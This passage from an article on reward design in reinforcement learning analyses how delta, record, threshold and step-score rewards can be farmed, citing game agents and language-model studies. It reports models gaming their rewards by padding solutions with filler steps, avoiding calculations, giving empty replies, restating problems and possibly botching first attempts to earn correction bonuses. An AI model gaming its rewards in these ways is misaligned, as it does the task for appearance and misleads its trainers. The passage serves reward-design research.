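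Penalizing damage as well would stop the farming, but a plain signed delta would discourage fighting, which the game requires, even if the agent always healed afterwards. The agents discounted at γ = 0.997. If a creature loses all its health and the agent heals it 300 steps later, the penalty is 2.5, but the reward for healing is worth only about 1.0 when discounted to the time of the loss. The corrected delta, with health as the potential, avoids this.

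A signed delta can also mislead the agent when the metric falls for a reason unrelated to the task. For the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Peter Whidden, who later co-wrote the paper with Pleines, rewarded an agent for the total level of the creatures in its party. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent used the computer in a Pokémon Center to put a few creatures into storage. The party's total level dropped sharply, and the agent lost a large amount of reward. It then avoided Pokémon Centers, and so never healed its party, until Whidden changed the reward.

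For example, a party with levels 14, 6 and 5 has a total of 25. An agent that stores the two weaker creatures loses 11 points, even though the player still owns them. Withdrawing them would earn the points back, but an agent that still presses buttons mostly at random will rarely do so, and it learns from the loss. Ignoring losses would let the agent earn 11 points each time it stored and withdrew the same two creatures. Counting stored creatures in the total would be a better fix, because storing or withdrawing a creature would then leave the metric unchanged.

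Pleines and colleagues kept a reward for party levels but cut its value by three quarters once the levels added up to 22, to discourage endless fights with wild creatures. Agents trained without any level reward did slightly better, completing an average of 4.6 of 7 milestones against 4.2 for the baseline. Their strongest creature reached about the same level as the baseline's, probably because the battles required by the story provided enough experience.

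The reward for new map squares is also one-sided, but the agent cannot farm it by going back and forth because the number of squares visited never falls within an episode. The size of the reward still affected behavior. Without the reward, agents visited about 35 squares and reached no milestone. At ten times the normal size, they explored almost exclusively, avoiding battles and menus to save steps, and only 4% beat the first gym leader, compared with 99% of the baseline agents.

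Discounting also led agents that could pick their own first creature to consistently take Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. Picking any creature earns an immediate reward, and reaching Squirtle takes one more button press. At γ = 0.997, that delay reduces the reward by only 0.3%, but the first gym battle was more than 3,000 steps away, too distant for Squirtle's advantage there to outweigh the loss.

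*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents trained on the game that often end up repeating actions, opening menus or wandering, even with heavy shaping. It adds mechanisms to the environment to counter loops and repeated button presses.

### Percentage changes

A percentage delta gives a reward of (m′ − m)/m. It penalizes losses, but it measures a fall and the recovery from it against different starting values. If m goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, the agent receives −0.5 and then +1, for a net reward of 0.5.

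In general, if m falls by a fraction d and then fully recovers, the agent earns

−d + d/(1 − d) = d²/(1 − d).

When the reward is the relative change in a metric, a 10% fall followed by a full recovery gives a net reward of about 0.01, while a 90% fall and recovery gives 8.1. If 50 of 100 tests pass, an editing agent could get that 8.1 by breaking 45 passing tests in one edit and restoring them in the next, but would get only 1 for repairing all 50 failing tests in one edit.

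Percentage deltas give a positive total reward over any cycle in which the metric changes. If x is the ratio m′/m, the percentage delta is x − 1. For any positive x, x − 1 is at least ln x, with equality only when x = 1. The logarithms of the ratios add up to zero over a cycle because the metric ends where it started, so the percentage deltas must add up to more than zero.

The designer can fix this by using the logarithm of the ratio, ln(m′/m), as the reward. Halving the metric then gives −0.693 and doubling it gives +0.693. Since ln(m′/m) = ln m′ − ln m, this is an ordinary signed delta with ln m as the metric, and with discounting the corrected form is γ ln m′ − ln m. The metric has to stay above zero, so for a count such as passing tests the designer can use ln(m + 1). Dividing every change by the same fixed number, such as the value of m at the start of the episode, also makes gains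 and losses cancel.

Taking logarithms makes the agent risk-averse if the delta is its whole reward. Suppose one policy always finishes with 50 passing tests, and another finishes with 10 or 100 with equal probability. The second averages 55 tests, but its average logarithm is 3.45, compared with 3.91 for the first. An agent that maximises the log ratio therefore picks the first policy. This does not happen when the designer adds the corrected form to a separate task reward, because potential-based shaping does not change the ranking of policies.

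### Rewards that ignore the size of a gain

Some designs pay a fixed amount for any improvement, large or small. Yu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic*, use one for planning delivery routes. Their search method repeatedly removes some customers from a set of routes and inserts them again, hoping to lower the total cost. One agent chooses the rule for removing customers, and another chooses the rule for putting them back. The second agent receives

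- 20 if the new cost beats the best found so far,
- 10 if it beats the cost before the operation but not the best so far,
- −0.1 otherwise.

A small bonus for using neglected rules comes on top.

Suppose the cost can fall from 1,000 to 900. A single operation that saves all 100 earns a reward of 20. Ten operations that save 10 each earn 200, or 130 at the discount factor of 0.9 that Yu and colleagues used. The reward thus favours many small improvements over one large one. It also favours alternating between worse and better routes. If the search accepts a worse solution, the agent loses 0.1 for making the routes worse and earns 10 for improving them again, so each pair of steps earns 9.9 without beating the best cost.

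The agent that removes customers earns a higher base reward if the cost right after removal is at or below the best so far, plus an amount that grows as the cost falls further. But taking customers off a route normally lowers its cost, and the agent receives the reward before the customers are put back. It can therefore raise its reward by removing more customers, or those that add the most cost, whether or not the finished routes improve.

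Yu and colleagues report no exploit. On 54 routing problems with delivery time windows, their method beat the classic version of the search on 34, lost on 14 and tied on 6, with average savings below half a percent. The agents had few ways to game the reward because they chose among a handful of rules, could remove only 10% to 40% of the customers at once and had no direct control over the size of each improvement. An agent that writes its own edits can control that size, for example by splitting one repair into ten.

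Rewarding the agent for the reduction in cost would remove the incentive to split improvements. If the rewards for small reductions late in a search are then too small for the agent to learn from, the designer can scale the reward up or use a log ratio. With either change, the total reward still depends only on the starting and final costs.

### Earning reward from measurement noise

An agent can profit from a one-sided delta without changing anything, provided the measurements are noisy. Suppose the true value of m stays constant but each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2·σ. Half of these differences are positive, and the agent keeps those and ignores the rest. Its expected reward per step is

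E[max(0, difference)] = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

Some tests pass or fail at random, for instance because they depend on timing. If this gives the editing agent's score a standard deviation of 2 tests, an agent whose edits change nothing still earns about 1.13 per edit. Over 50 edits that comes to about 56, nearly as much as the 60 it could earn by repairing the whole program. If the agent made the score noisier, raising the standard deviation to 6, it would earn about 169 over 50 edits.

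With a signed delta and no discounting, the errors in all but the first and last readings cancel, and the remaining errors average zero however long the episode runs. Noise still slows learning, because each reward is a less reliable measure of the preceding edit's effect.

A designer who has to keep a one-sided delta can weaken the exploit by averaging readings or ignoring small gains. Averaging four readings halves σ and therefore the idle agent's reward. Rewarding only gains above 2.8σ cuts the idle agent's reward from 0.56σ to about 0.08σ per step, but it also withholds reward for real improvements below that size.

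### Paying only for new records

A record reward is the amount, if any, by which m exceeds its best value so far in the episode. If b is that record before a step and b′ is the record after it, the step's reward is b′ − b. The undiscounted return is therefore the final record minus the first one. Because the record never falls, the agent earns nothing by breaking and restoring the same tests.

This table compares the three forms over 50 undiscounted edits, starting from 40 passing tests. The figures are illustrative, and only the last row includes noise.

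| Behaviour | Signed delta | One-sided delta | Record reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything, never losing a test | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Break 30 tests and restore them, 25 times | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Make no change, with noise of σ = 2 | 0 | 56 | 4.5 |

Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, uses a record reward to train an electron microscope controller. With a limited time budget, the controller chooses between taking images, which show the sample's structure, and taking spectra, which measure its response at one location. One of the controller's two objectives is to find a strong response. When a spectrum beats the strongest response so far, the controller receives the difference divided by a scale that stays fixed after the first few measurements. Images and weaker spectra earn zero. Kalinin shows that the rewards telescope, so their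 total is the final record minus the initial one, divided by the scale.

Kalinin also states the assumption behind this design. The experiments replay an existing dataset and add no noise to the spectra, so the model does not cover errors in the record or repeated measurements. On a real instrument, an agent could raise its record by measuring the same spot until noise produces a higher reading. After a first reading and 50 repeats, the highest reading will on average be about 2.26σ above the true value, which is the source of the 4.5 in the table. The reward from repeating measurements shrinks much faster than under a one-sided delta, because each new record is harder to beat by chance.

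A record set by a lucky reading can also deny the agent reward for later progress. If the true score is 42 but a lucky reading sets the record at 46, the agent earns nothing for raising the true score to 45. Averaging several readings before updating the record reduces both problems. Kalinin's controller can't repeat a spectrum, because it may take one only at a location it has not yet measured. Noise could still make its record too high, because the strongest of many single readings is likely to be a lucky one.

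The state has to include the record. Suppose the program passes 60 tests and the next edit fixes five more. If the record is 60, the edit earns 5, but if the record is 90, it earns nothing. An agent that sees only the program and its test results can't tell these situations apart. Kalinin includes the best measured response among the twenty quantities that the controller observes.

A reward for setting new records is not reduced when performance later falls. An editing agent that reaches 95 passing tests and then breaks the program keeps the 55 points it earned. This does not matter when the goal is to find the strongest response in a sample, because the measurement remains valid whatever the controller does next. A program can be left broken, so the designer should save and deliver the version that set the record.

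Kalinin's second objective is to learn how structure relates to response across the whole sample. Its reward is a signed delta, but the weighting can keep gains and losses from cancelling. The reward is the drop in a prediction model's uncertainty, multiplied by N/(N + N₀), where N is the number of spectra so far and N₀ is a constant. The weight starts low and grows because early predictions are unreliable. The reward is negative when uncertainty rises, as it can after a new spectrum. If N₀ is 10, a rise of 0.2 after 10 spectra gives a reward of −0.10, and a fall of 0.2 after 30 spectra gives +0.15. Uncertainty returns to its starting value, but the controller's total reward is +0.05.

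Kalinin notes that these rewards do not add up to the total change in uncertainty and that the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover them. Putting the weight inside the metric, so that each step's reward is the old weighted uncertainty minus the new one, would make gains and losses cancel again. But it would also penalize the controller whenever the weight grew, which happens with every spectrum.

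Uncertainty was a doubtful guide to prediction error. For two of the three prediction models that Kalinin tested, a drop in uncertainty had little connection with an immediate drop in error. For the third, a convolutional neural network, predictions tended to get worse as uncertainty fell. Changing the weights cannot correct this mismatch between uncertainty and error.

### Lowering the starting value

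Even when gains and losses cancel exactly, the total delta reward is the final metric minus the starting metric, so an agent that can influence the start can increase its reward by raising the end or lowering the start. Potential-based shaping subtracts the starting potential from every return, which is harmless as long as every policy starts with the same potential. If the agent's actions help determine the starting potential, each point by which the agent lowers it adds a point to the return.

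Suppose the designer takes the first test count after the editing agent's first edit instead of before it. The agent can use that edit to delete working code and leave only 10 tests passing. Repairing the program completely then earns a reward of 90 instead of 60. The signed delta penalizes every measured loss, but this loss came before the first measurement. The vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt each morning gains extra reward in the same way if the day's first measurement comes after it has brought in the dirt.

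Paying for the starting value as well does not always help. Suppose the agent earns m₀ for its first result and a times the improvement after that. Its return is

m₀ + a·(m_T − m₀) = a·m_T − (a − 1)·m₀.

At a = 1, the starting value does not affect the total reward. A designer who wants to encourage improvement may choose a larger a, which again rewards a low start. At a = 3, an agent that can reach the same final score either way gets 60 more reward by making its first score 30 points worse. Training a language model to correct its own first answer can create this incentive, because the first answer sets the baseline.

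The simplest fix is to measure the baseline before the agent acts, or to use a fixed reference such as the 40 tests the original program passes. If the agent has to produce the first result itself, the weight on improvement should not exceed the weight on that first result.

### Baselines that move

Some designers compare the current metric m with a moving average μ of past values. If the average moves a fraction β of the way toward m at each step, then μ′ = μ + β(m − μ), and a reward of m − μ equals (μ′ − μ)/β. The undiscounted rewards therefore sum to the total change in the average divided by β, so a cycle that returns the average to its starting value yields no net reward.

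If the agent receives reward only when m is above the average, gains and losses no longer cancel. Suppose β = 0.1, the editing agent has 90 passing tests, and the average is also 90. An agent that keeps all 90 earns nothing. If it lets the count fall to 50 for ten edits, the average falls to about 64. When it restores the tests, it earns 26 on the first edit and smaller amounts on later edits as the average catches up, for a total of about 260.

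The potential function itself may also change, for example because the designer estimates it from the agent's experience during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, keep the guarantee in this case by adding time to the potential:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in state s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. The designer therefore has to store each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtract that stored value when it leaves. Recomputing both potentials at every step brings back the error from the test-suite example in the previous section. An agent whose behaviour affects the updates could then learn to lower a state's potential just before leaving it.

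If the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered that state, Devlin and Kudenko's proof places no limit on how long or how much the potential changes. They illustrated this with random potentials that never stabilise. Researchers had previously assumed that the agent could not converge until its shaping reward did. The proof sums over an infinite sequence of states, so in finite episodes the potential must still be zero at the end.

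Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing initial Q-values. This equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because initial values cannot reflect later changes. For a single agent, this affects only how it explores on the way to the optimal policy. When several agents learn together, shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Different exploration can still lead the agents to a different equilibrium, which may be worse.

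## Progress rewards in the training of language models

A language model usually solves a maths problem in a series of written steps. In reinforcement learning terms, each step is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. The task reward, called the success reward, comes only at the end. It is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

A process reward model gives feedback before the solution is complete. It is a second language model that reads the question and the solution so far and estimates whether the latest step is correct, often as a number from 0 to 1. It is trained on labelled steps. People can write the labels, but a cheaper method has another language model finish the solution several times from each step, and counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A step that adds nothing can therefore count as correct if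 the work before it was sound.

Adding up the scores rewards a model for taking extra steps, because each score measures a level rather than a change, and any positive score raises the return. Six steps scored at 0.9 give a return of 5.4 and twelve give 10.8, even if the last six contribute nothing. The editing agent had the same incentive when it received the level of m after every edit.

### Answers padded with empty steps

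Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of this incentive in training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus the raw score of every step.

The model learned to write many very short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, a solution for finding the tenth term of a sequence began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9 without helping to solve the problem. Later steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but 39 filler steps at 0.13 each earn more reward than a correct answer, and this solution had so many that its return reached 146.42.

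The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH. For greedy accuracy, the model always picks its most likely next word, and for sampled accuracy it picks each word at random in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
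| With raw step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With normalised step scores | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Raw step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its level before training after the first of five passes through the data, and the model got worse after that. Normalised scores only delayed the damage, with greedy accuracy still at 29.66% after two passes. The outcome reward model, which predicts whether a finished answer is right, made no difference, probably because the success reward already contains that information.

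### How Clip and Delta remove the profit

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Write r_k for the score of step k in a solution of K steps. Clip replaces each score with

min(r_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above η earn nothing, and weaker steps cost the model something, so no step can earn a positive reward.

Delta takes differences between neighbouring scores:

- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step before the second-to-last
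- r_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which the success reward already covers

Here is an invented solution with two filler steps, where η = 0.8. The last column sums the Delta rewards from each step to the end.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Sum of Delta from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
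| Filler | 0.15 | −0.65 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Filler | 0.15 | −0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Final answer | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.30 | −1.60 | 0.90 | |

Without the filler, the totals would be 3.00 for the raw scores, −0.30 for Clip and 0.90 for Delta. Filler raises the raw-score total, lowers the Clip total and does not change the Delta total.

Delta subtracts the next score from the current one, so the reward is positive when the next score is lower, the reverse of the delta rewards discussed so far. The sign is reversed because the training algorithm credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. All the later scores cancel out of that sum and leave r_k, so each step gets credit for its own score exactly once, plus the success reward. With the usual sign, the sum from step k would be the last score minus r_(k−1), and the step's own score would cancel out.

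The return stays bounded for the same reason. The Delta rewards over a whole solution add up to the first step's score, which is at most 1 however long the solution gets.

Delta alone still creates a small incentive to delay the final answer, because each earlier step gets credit for its own score plus the success reward, while the last step gets only the success reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no clipped score is above zero. Clip has the opposite weakness of favoring shorter solutions, which have fewer steps that can lose reward.

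Clip and Delta together had the best greedy accuracy, but the gains are small. Delta's lead over the success reward alone is 0.10 points, or five problems out of 5,000. Gao and colleagues also trained five other models with up to 7 billion parameters. On five of the six models, Clip and Delta together beat the success reward alone by 0.2 to 0.9 points of greedy accuracy on MATH, and on the sixth they scored 0.4 points lower. Most of the improvement from training came from the success reward, and Clip and Delta mainly kept the step scores from doing harm.

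Simpler fixes only partly removed the exploit. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand and compared the returns, without training a model on these rewards. With a penalty for each step, solutions padded with nonsense or a repeated middle step still had higher returns than the originals. Adding a step lowers the return only if the step scores below the penalty. With a penalty of 0.3, filler scoring 0.15 lowers the return by 0.15, but a copy of a good step scoring 0.9 adds 0.6. Averaging the scores over the steps also failed when the padding repeated the last sentence often enough. Repeating the best step raises the average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.7, and three more copies of the first step raise the average to 0.82.

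### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a method that values a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of its step scores, so adding good steps does not raise the value. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets credit equal to that score, and later steps get zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, and measured its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. With summed step scores and no success reward, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to plan and never calculate, because the process reward model scored planning steps higher than calculations and gave wrong steps negative scores, a risk the model avoided by not calculating. This exploit differed from the padding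 that Gao and colleagues saw. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, against 48.3% for the success reward alone.

The minimum keeps a solution's value within the range of a single score, even though it does not telescope. PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted average in which a score r has weight exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1. Low scores dominate this average, but enough high ones can still raise it. A solution with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 has a value of 0.51, and adding 99 more copies of the 0.9 step would raise it to 0.76.

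In practice, much shorter responses received higher rewards. At about step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to leave the answer empty. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives an opening remark a high score even when nothing follows. When the worst step sets the value of a response, each further step can lower that value but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw this behavior in every run that used step scores alone.

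They fixed this by supplying the known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, so that the model also received some success reward. Training then stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. Almost all of the mixture's lead over the success reward alone comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the success reward alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the success reward alone 45.3%. The results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence for the mixture, which scored 47.6% against 43.8%, because that lead does not depend on one small test.

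Checking solutions against known answers did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step scores, training collapsed at step 365, five updates after the model first produced long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model then repeated itself in ways that their repetition detector missed.

### Crediting only new progress

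A record reward also gives no credit for repetition. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one in SCPO, a method for training language models that act over many turns. SCPO addresses a problem in ordinary training, where every step of a failed attempt counts against the model, including the useful ones.

The agent makes several attempts at each task. SCPO takes the longest successful attempt as a reference and uses a fixed text-comparison model to match the steps of failed attempts against it. A step earns credit only if it closely resembles a reference step later than any already credited. For example, an agent that opens the right cupboard five times earns credit for it at most once.

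Xu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model succeeded on 93.7% of tasks, and on 90.1% when they removed the rule about the furthest point. This difference is weak evidence on its own, since each figure averages three training runs, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 1.6. Success fell most on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp (88.6% to 66.5%) and moving two objects (90.9% to 77.8%). On two easier types of task, the model reached 100% without the rule.

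The credit for a step depends on how closely it matches the reference, not on how far the agent has advanced, so the credits do not add up to the distance covered. A step that jumps from the second reference position to the ninth earns one credit, while seven steps that visit each position in turn can earn seven. The total is capped because each reference position earns credit only once, but the agent still earns more by following the reference closely, including its detours. Xu and colleagues prefer a long reference for the intermediate steps it contains. When they used the shortest successful attempt as the reference, the success rate fell to 91.7%.

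The agent could also earn credit for steps that look right but achieve nothing, because the comparison model compares the wording of steps, not their effects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they saw no clear improvement in early trials on maths and code, where a correct step and a subtly wrong one can look almost the same. The harm is limited because a failed attempt still counts as a failure overall, and the extra credit changes only how its steps compare with each other and with similar steps elsewhere.

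### Paying for changes in the chance of success

Instead of asking whether a step is correct, a designer can ask how much it improves the chance of reaching the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure that chance with a second model, the prover, which finishes the solution many times from a given point. If Q_k is the share of its attempts that succeed after step k, the reward for the step is

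Q_k − Q_(k−1).

They train another model, a process advantage verifier, to predict these changes so that the prover need not run at every step.

If the values are exact, the rewards telescope. Q for a complete solution is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the rewards sum to the success reward minus the prover's chance of success from the question alone. This is undiscounted potential-based shaping with the prover's chance of success as the potential, so padding a solution with extra steps does not increase its total reward.

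When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level of Q_k itself, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a question does not lower the prover's chance of solving it, so the step received a large reward without making progress. Training got stuck on this behavior, although correct answers would have received more reward. In one example, the model then evaluated an expression as −2 when its value is −12. Rewarding the change in Q instead gives a restatement a reward of roughly zero.

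Setlur and colleagues credit a step with the change it makes in the prover's chance of success, times a weight α, plus the chance that the model in training succeeds after it. The step rewards teach the model something new because this credit leaves out the later changes, which would make the sum telescope into the success reward. The credit is more informative as a result, but it no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. For example, suppose the prover succeeds 90% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the model in training would succeed 90% of the time after A and always after B. B is the better step, but for any α above 0.25 the model gets more credit for A.

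The choice of prover therefore matters. If the prover is the model in training, the method reduces to training on the success reward. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues recommend provers in between, such as the base model with several tries. If the base model's chance of success in a single try is 10% after one step and 20% after another, four tries raise the chances to 34% and 59%, which widens the gap. With 32 tries they become 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap almost disappears.

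In experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, models trained with progress rewards were over 7% more accurate on MATH than those trained with an outcome reward model, and matched their accuracy after about a sixth of the training. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both model sizes.

The language model can still exploit errors in the verifier's predictions. If the verifier predicts each change separately, these errors need not cancel out. The model would then be rewarded every time it wrote a phrase that the verifier wrongly scored as progress.

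### Information gain over several turns

An agent that searches the web for an answer may take many turns, and having a prover finish the task from each one is expensive. A 2025 method called IGPO uses the model's own confidence in the known answer as the metric. As *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes it, the reward for a turn is

log p(answer after the turn) − log p(answer before the turn),

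where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The last turn instead earns a score for how closely the agent's own answer overlaps with the correct one. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes the gain as a change in the probability and rescales it turn by turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, defines it through the probability of success and names the need for a reliable estimate of that probability at every turn as the method's main limitation.

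Without discounting, the raw gains telescope to the log-probability of the answer after the last search minus its log-probability at the start.

IGPO then normalises the gains within each group of attempts. This can undo the cancellation, because the total then depends on the number of turns as well as on what the agent learned. Normalising typically means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. If the average gain is 0.4, a turn that finds nothing scores below zero, which encourages the agent to stop early. The same turn scores above zero if the average is −0.1, so the agent is encouraged to keep going.

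Logarithms also give large rewards for small improvements when the starting probability is very low. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% earns 2.3, the same as raising it from 10% to 100%. An attempt can therefore earn a large reward and still fail.

If the metric depends on the whole conversation, an agent may also raise the probability of the right answer by listing twenty possible answers, without finding any evidence for it. *CIGPO* (2026) guards against this by computing the probability from the question and the evidence the agent has read. It also uses a frozen copy of the model, so the agent's growing confidence during training does not affect the reward.

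Two methods use information gain to guide the search for good attempts. When a turn lowers the answer's probability, *TreeHCA* (2026) returns to the point before that turn and samples alternatives. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to choose which attempts to extend. Using the gain to guide search weakens the incentive to game the measure but does not remove it, because the model still learns from attempts chosen using that measure.

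*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards an agent for each new piece of information it learns by questioning a user, up to a maximum per question. A question that yields nothing incurs a turn penalty. Without the maximum, the counts of new pieces would telescope to the total learned, however the agent divided them among questions. The maximum means that the agent can earn more by splitting the same information across several questions. If the maximum is three, one question that yields five pieces earns credit for three, but two questions that yield three and two earn credit for all five. The maximum keeps one lucky question from dominating the training signal, and the method's other reward term, which looks ahead to later turns, may offset the incentive to split.

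### Bonuses for improving on a first attempt

A model that can correct its own mistakes is useful, so some designers let it answer twice and reward the improvement. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a method, SCoRe. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each attempt is right. The first attempt earns r₁, and the second earns

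r₂ + α·(r₂ − r₁).

The two together earn (1 + α)·r₂ − (α − 1)·r₁. If α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, the model gains from a low starting value, as in the previous section. With α = 10, the totals are as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

A model that knows the answer earns a reward of 2 by giving it on both attempts. It earns more on average by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong, as long as it gets the second right more than 18% of the time.

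Kumar and colleagues designed the bonus to address the opposite problem. Ordinary training taught the model to give its best answer first and not change it, so it never learned to correct its answers. In the first of their method's two stages, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards and the bonus applies.

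The penalty in the first stage keeps first attempts from getting much better or worse, so it also discourages weak first attempts, although that was not its stated purpose. The second stage keeps only a weaker penalty and trains the model on the sum of both attempts' rewards, so an incentive to get the first attempt wrong remains.

First-attempt accuracy shows no clear sign of weakening. On MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 52.6% to 60.0% on first attempts and from 41.4% to 64.4% on second attempts. Training tends to raise first-attempt accuracy anyway, so the better comparison is with the same training without the bonus, which also produced 60.0% on first attempts but 62.6% on second attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first attempts fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems, while second attempts rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

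In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two other models with SCoRe, using α = 10. Average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma-2 9B. The other training methods in the comparison reached about 37% on Gemma, so SCoRe's first answers could have been more accurate. The bonus may have contributed to this gap, but SCoRe's training also kept first answers close to the original model's for half of its duration, and results varied widely across its three runs.

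Abbasloo and Cheng's method has a model answer a question, argue against its answer, judge the argument and then answer again. They write that the exploit, in which the model weakens its first answer to leave something to correct, "has been observed in this codebase", but they give no figures for how often it happened or how far accuracy fell.

Their published reward leaves little to gain from it. A correct first answer earns 1, and so does a correct final answer. The final answer earns 2 only if the first answer and the opposing argument's answer were both wrong. A model that is right both times therefore earns 2, and a model that starts wrong and recovers earns 1 or 2, so a deliberate mistake can at best break even. (A correct judgement of the argument earns a further 0.4 in every case.)

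They also required every version of the method to pass a check on first-answer accuracy, comparing versions at the same point in training. Accuracy did not fall, and with the final method it averaged 55.6% on Qwen3-8B and 36.9% on Gemma. A second check tested whether models raised their score by copying the opposing answer. Models copied it in 69% of final answers when they received no reward for their judgement, and in about 40% when they did. Neither check would detect a model that refuses to change a wrong answer, so the reward includes a separate penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a correct challenge, equal to the penalty for giving up a correct answer.

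## Bonuses for crossing a threshold

A threshold bonus is a fixed reward, b, for bringing the metric m up to a set level τ. Designers pay it in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- once per episode, the first time m reaches τ
- at every upward crossing, whenever m moves from below τ to τ or higher
- at every step above the level, whenever a step ends with m at τ or higher

An instruction such as "give 10 for passing 80 tests" fits all of them, but each makes a different behaviour profitable.

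### Stopping, crossing and waiting

Suppose the editing agent can make up to 50 edits, starts with 40 of 100 tests passing and can earn a bonus of 10 at a threshold of 80. The episode ends early if all the tests pass. The table compares three policies that reach 80 on the tenth edit and then behave differently. The figures are illustrative and undiscounted, and the bonus is the only reward.

| Behaviour after reaching 80 | Once per episode | Every crossing | Every step above |
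|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 10 | 410 |
| Break one test and restore it, repeatedly | 10 | 210 | 210 |
| Repair everything by the twentieth edit | 10 | 10 | 110 |

If the bonus is given only once, the agent has no reason to continue after reaching 80, and if edits carry any penalty, it does best to stop there. A bonus for every crossing rewards the agent for repeatedly breaking and repairing the program. If the bonus is given for every step at or above 80, the agent does best to wait, and a full repair earns the least because it ends the episode and stops the bonuses.

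Adding a task reward of 100 for passing every test solves the problem only if the agent can get the bonus just once. In that case, it repairs the whole program and earns 110. If it gets the bonus at every crossing, it can earn 260 by crossing back and forth until the fortieth edit and then repairing the rest. If it gets the bonus at every step past the threshold, it can earn 510 by getting 99 tests to pass, waiting, and fixing the last one on the fiftieth edit.

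Without a limit on edits, the agent may never finish. Suppose it is above the threshold and could finish on its next edit for a task reward of R. If it receives a bonus b at every step above the threshold, finishing is better only when R exceeds γb/(1−γ), the discounted value of the bonuses it would give up. If it receives the bonus only for crossing the threshold, and can drop below and cross again every two edits, R has to exceed γb/(1−γ²). For b = 10 and γ = 0.99, R has to exceed 990 in the first case and about 500 in the second.

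### Risk on either side of the threshold

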